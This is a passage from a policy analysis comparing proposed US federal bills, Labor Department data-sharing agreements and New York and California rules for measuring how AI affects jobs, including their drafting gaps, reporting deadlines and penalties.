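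The new rule also has a drafting gap because it mentions only mass layoffs, which the WARN Act treats separately from plant closings. An employer that replaced 40% of a call center's workers with AI would therefore have to disclose it, while one that closed the whole center because of AI apparently would not. Congress could fix this by adding the words "plant closing".

The PREPARE Act would also produce two kinds of information that the Clarity Act would not. A pilot project would track which jobs people in at least 15 occupations move to, so officials could see, for example, whether former claims clerks were becoming bookkeepers. BLS or another body would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years. Each forecast would normally be a range with a 60% chance of containing the true number. The Labor Department would later have to publish a score for the forecasts'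 accuracy, which would be valuable because predictions about AI and jobs differ so much.

### Warner's voluntary bill

Warner introduced the Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) with Budd on April 30, 2026. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let AI providers and their larger business customers voluntarily send the Labor Department data on how people use AI. The data would show how use breaks down by broad activity (such as writing, coding and translation), by place and, where feasible, by age, and how it changes over time. BLS would run the program in coordination with the Census Bureau, and the department would publish the combined figures in a database.

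The database would not include job counts. If use of AI for customer service doubled in Nebraska, the database could not show whether companies there had dismissed staff or were just answering more calls. The bill also bars participants from submitting performance data on particular employers.

Even the data on AI use would be incomplete. The bill excludes systems that a company builds mainly for itself, so a bank could replace staff with in-house software without affecting the figures. Providers also could not share anything that their contracts with customers forbid. Large companies are the customers most likely to negotiate such terms, so the data might describe individuals and small firms better than the listed companies that would report first under the Clarity Act.

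Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, FedScoop reported. Their support matters because a voluntary program needs the companies that hold the data. They also risk little by supporting it, because any of them could decline to take part and federal agencies could not treat them less favorably for declining.

The timing suggests that Warner's second bill isn't a retreat from his first, because he and Hawley asked BLS to count AI layoffs only a month before he introduced the voluntary bill. The two bills rest on different accounts of what AI is doing. The voluntary one includes a finding that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks and skills "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations", while Hawley promoted the Clarity Act by saying that AI is already replacing American workers. Warner could consistently support both if he thinks the large job losses are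 still to come. He may also want whatever data Congress will agree to collect, and companies are much less likely to fight a voluntary program.

Nothing in the bills would stop both programs from operating together. The same BLS commissioner would run them, and both bills use the same definition of AI. The usage data could also help detect AI washing. If software companies reported 10,000 AI layoffs in a quarter when the use of AI for coding had barely changed, BLS would have reason to question those reports.

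As drafted, though, the two sets of data would be hard to match because the Clarity Act sorts job changes by industry, while the voluntary bill sorts AI use by activity, place and age. Adding occupations to the Clarity Act's form would let BLS compare, for example, layoffs of programmers with the use of AI for coding. The voluntary bill would also set up a working group on labor statistics that combine age and occupation, to show how people are faring early in their careers. Those statistics could fill two of the biggest gaps in the Clarity Act's counts without any new duty on employers.

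### The Labor Department's agreements with companies

The Trump administration has started collecting private-sector data without a new law. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the Labor Department to lead research on AI's effect on workers through an "AI workforce hub". In April 2026, the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said many of the companies involved had never shared data with the government in this way, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. He hoped the hub would become "the central source of truth" on AI and work.

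Sonderling told Axios in August that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data, and that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. He said the findings would be public. The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. They include the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, the workforce-software companies Workday and UKG, the staffing firms ManpowerGroup and Randstad, and large employers such as Walmart. Anthropic, which supports Warner's voluntary bill, isn't on the list.

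These partners could provide evidence that the Clarity Act would miss. A job site's listings might show that insurers were advertising fewer call-center jobs, even if no insurer had a layoff or an unfilled position to report. AI companies know which businesses buy their products. If the department could combine that information with payroll records, it could compare AI users with other firms, as Palagashvili recommended. Privacy rules and customer contracts might prevent this, and the list of partners doesn't specify what each will provide.

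The main weakness is that the partners choose what to share. OpenAI and Google sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in evidence that it makes workers more productive and little interest in evidence that it replaces them. They could share accurate figures on productivity and none on replaced workers, so Stockton's "central source of truth" is too strong a description for data collected this way. Outside economists would need access to enough of the data to check the department's conclusions.

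The PREPARE Act would give agreements like these a firmer legal basis. The department could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases, and the data would have to come with a description of known gaps and possible bias. After two years, the department would have to tell Congress how many companies had taken part and how good their data were. The bill would also require the department to set up a research hub within 90 days, but the administration has already announced one.

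### New York's annual reports

The closest counterpart to the Clarity Act is New York's AI Labor Information Act, sponsored by two Democrats, State Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson. The legislature passed it on June 4, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The Post-Journal (2026) reported that the state Senate passed it 38 to 22.

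Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed the bill as of December 5. She must act by the end of the year on bills the legislature sends her (National Law Review, *Governor Hochul Re-Elected*, 2026).

Governor Hochul's decision is hard to predict. She signed an earlier law on AI developers, the RAISE Act, after negotiating softer requirements, according to National Law Review. In November, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about possible errors. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and to possible conflicts with free speech, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Critics could also call a reporting form inflexible if a 51-person bakery and a global bank both had to fill it in. Her free speech objection seems less relevant here because it concerned artistic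 and expressive content.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require any business operating in the state to report by March 1 each year if it is publicly traded or has more than 50 employees. Wegmans, a family-owned supermarket chain based in Rochester, would have to file from the start, whereas under the Clarity Act it would wait for the Labor Department's regulations. The New York bill doesn't require the employees to work in the state or limit the figures to jobs there. A Texas software company with 60 employees, one of them in Buffalo, might therefore have to report layoffs in Austin. If other states adopted the same rules, several could count the same layoff.

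The bill covers reduced hours, which the Clarity Act's four counts leave out. But it counts people who lost their jobs and people who lost hours together, in a single number. If Ashbrook cut the working week of its 120 call-center staff from 40 hours to 35, it would report 120, the same as if it had dismissed them all. The form also has no count of retraining.

New York's causal test is much looser than the federal bill's. Employers would report changes due "in full or in part" to AI, so the travel company that laid off 100 people would report 90 of them in New York. Under the Clarity Act it would report 65 on the ordinary reading of "substantially due to", and fewer on stricter readings. Anyone comparing the two totals might think one was false. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, warned senators about this kind of problem at the July hearing and asked for common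 definitions "so that we compare apples to apples".

Employers would also have to describe why and how often they use AI, how people oversee it and how it handles sensitive personal data. These descriptions would make some exaggerated reports easier to spot. For example, a report that blamed AI for 200 job losses but described only a tool for summarizing meetings would raise doubts. Writing the descriptions would take more work than counting jobs, especially at a company where 5,000 people use a chatbot whenever they like. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, opposes the bill and calls the annual report "intensive" in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*.

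New York's labor department would have 120 days after the March 1 deadline to publish a summary by industry, location and business size, so a layoff in January 2027 might not be included in published data until late June 2028. Under the Clarity Act, the deadline for publishing data on the same layoff would be May 30, 2027. One critic quoted by National Law Review noted that AI changes quickly within a single reporting year, and suggested that the state work with AI companies instead of relying mainly on employers. Working with AI companies would be faster, but it would have the same weakness as the Labor Department's agreements.

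The first reports would be due too soon. The bill would take effect when Hochul signed it, so unless she negotiated a delay, employers would have to report by March 1, 2027, on a year for which few of them had kept the necessary records. The bill requires only estimates, which would make reporting easier.

An employer that didn't report could owe up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year. That is a lot for a small manufacturer, though little for a large bank. State Senator George Borrello, a Republican who voted against the bill, objected to the fine in particular. Few companies would pay much, because they would have 90 days to comply after a warning, and the state would have to waive or reduce the penalty for those that did. The bill has no separate penalty for a false report.

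If Hochul signs the bill, Congress will be able to learn from the results. No employer is known to have ticked the automation box on New York's layoff notices, and many of the same companies would have to file the new report. If a company left the box blank in 2026 but then estimated that AI had displaced 300 people that year, that would suggest the checkbox had failed because it was vague and carried no fine. If the company reported zero instead, AI might really have displaced nobody, or the fine for not reporting might not have made the company answer honestly.

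Unions including the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters have urged Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Hinchey calls it a "starting point" and says New York would be the first state with recurring data on AI and jobs.

### Other state notices and federal limits on state law

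California's new layoff notices will contain less information than New York's reports would, but the information will be more specific. Each notice covers a particular workplace and the job functions affected, so officials could distinguish layoffs at a call center in Fresno from layoffs in an accounting department in San Diego. They could not do this with the Clarity Act's form.

Federal law could override some of these state rules. In March 2026, the White House called for more federal tracking of how AI is changing the workforce and proposed limits on state AI laws. The effect of such limits on reporting rules would depend on the wording Congress chose. A ban on state laws about how companies develop AI would probably not affect New York's bill or California's notices, because they cover what employers disclose about jobs, but a ban on laws that burden companies for using AI could affect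 both. New York's questions about human oversight and personal data would be most at risk, since they look more like regulation of AI than a count of layoffs does.

The Workforce Transparency Act includes a finding that a federal framework could "reduce fragmentation across States", but it has no clause overriding state law. If Congress blocked state reporting rules and replaced them with only a voluntary program, there would be less information about AI layoffs than there is now. Blocking them would do less harm if Congress also passed the Clarity Act, but the small private employers that New York's bill covers might then never have to report.
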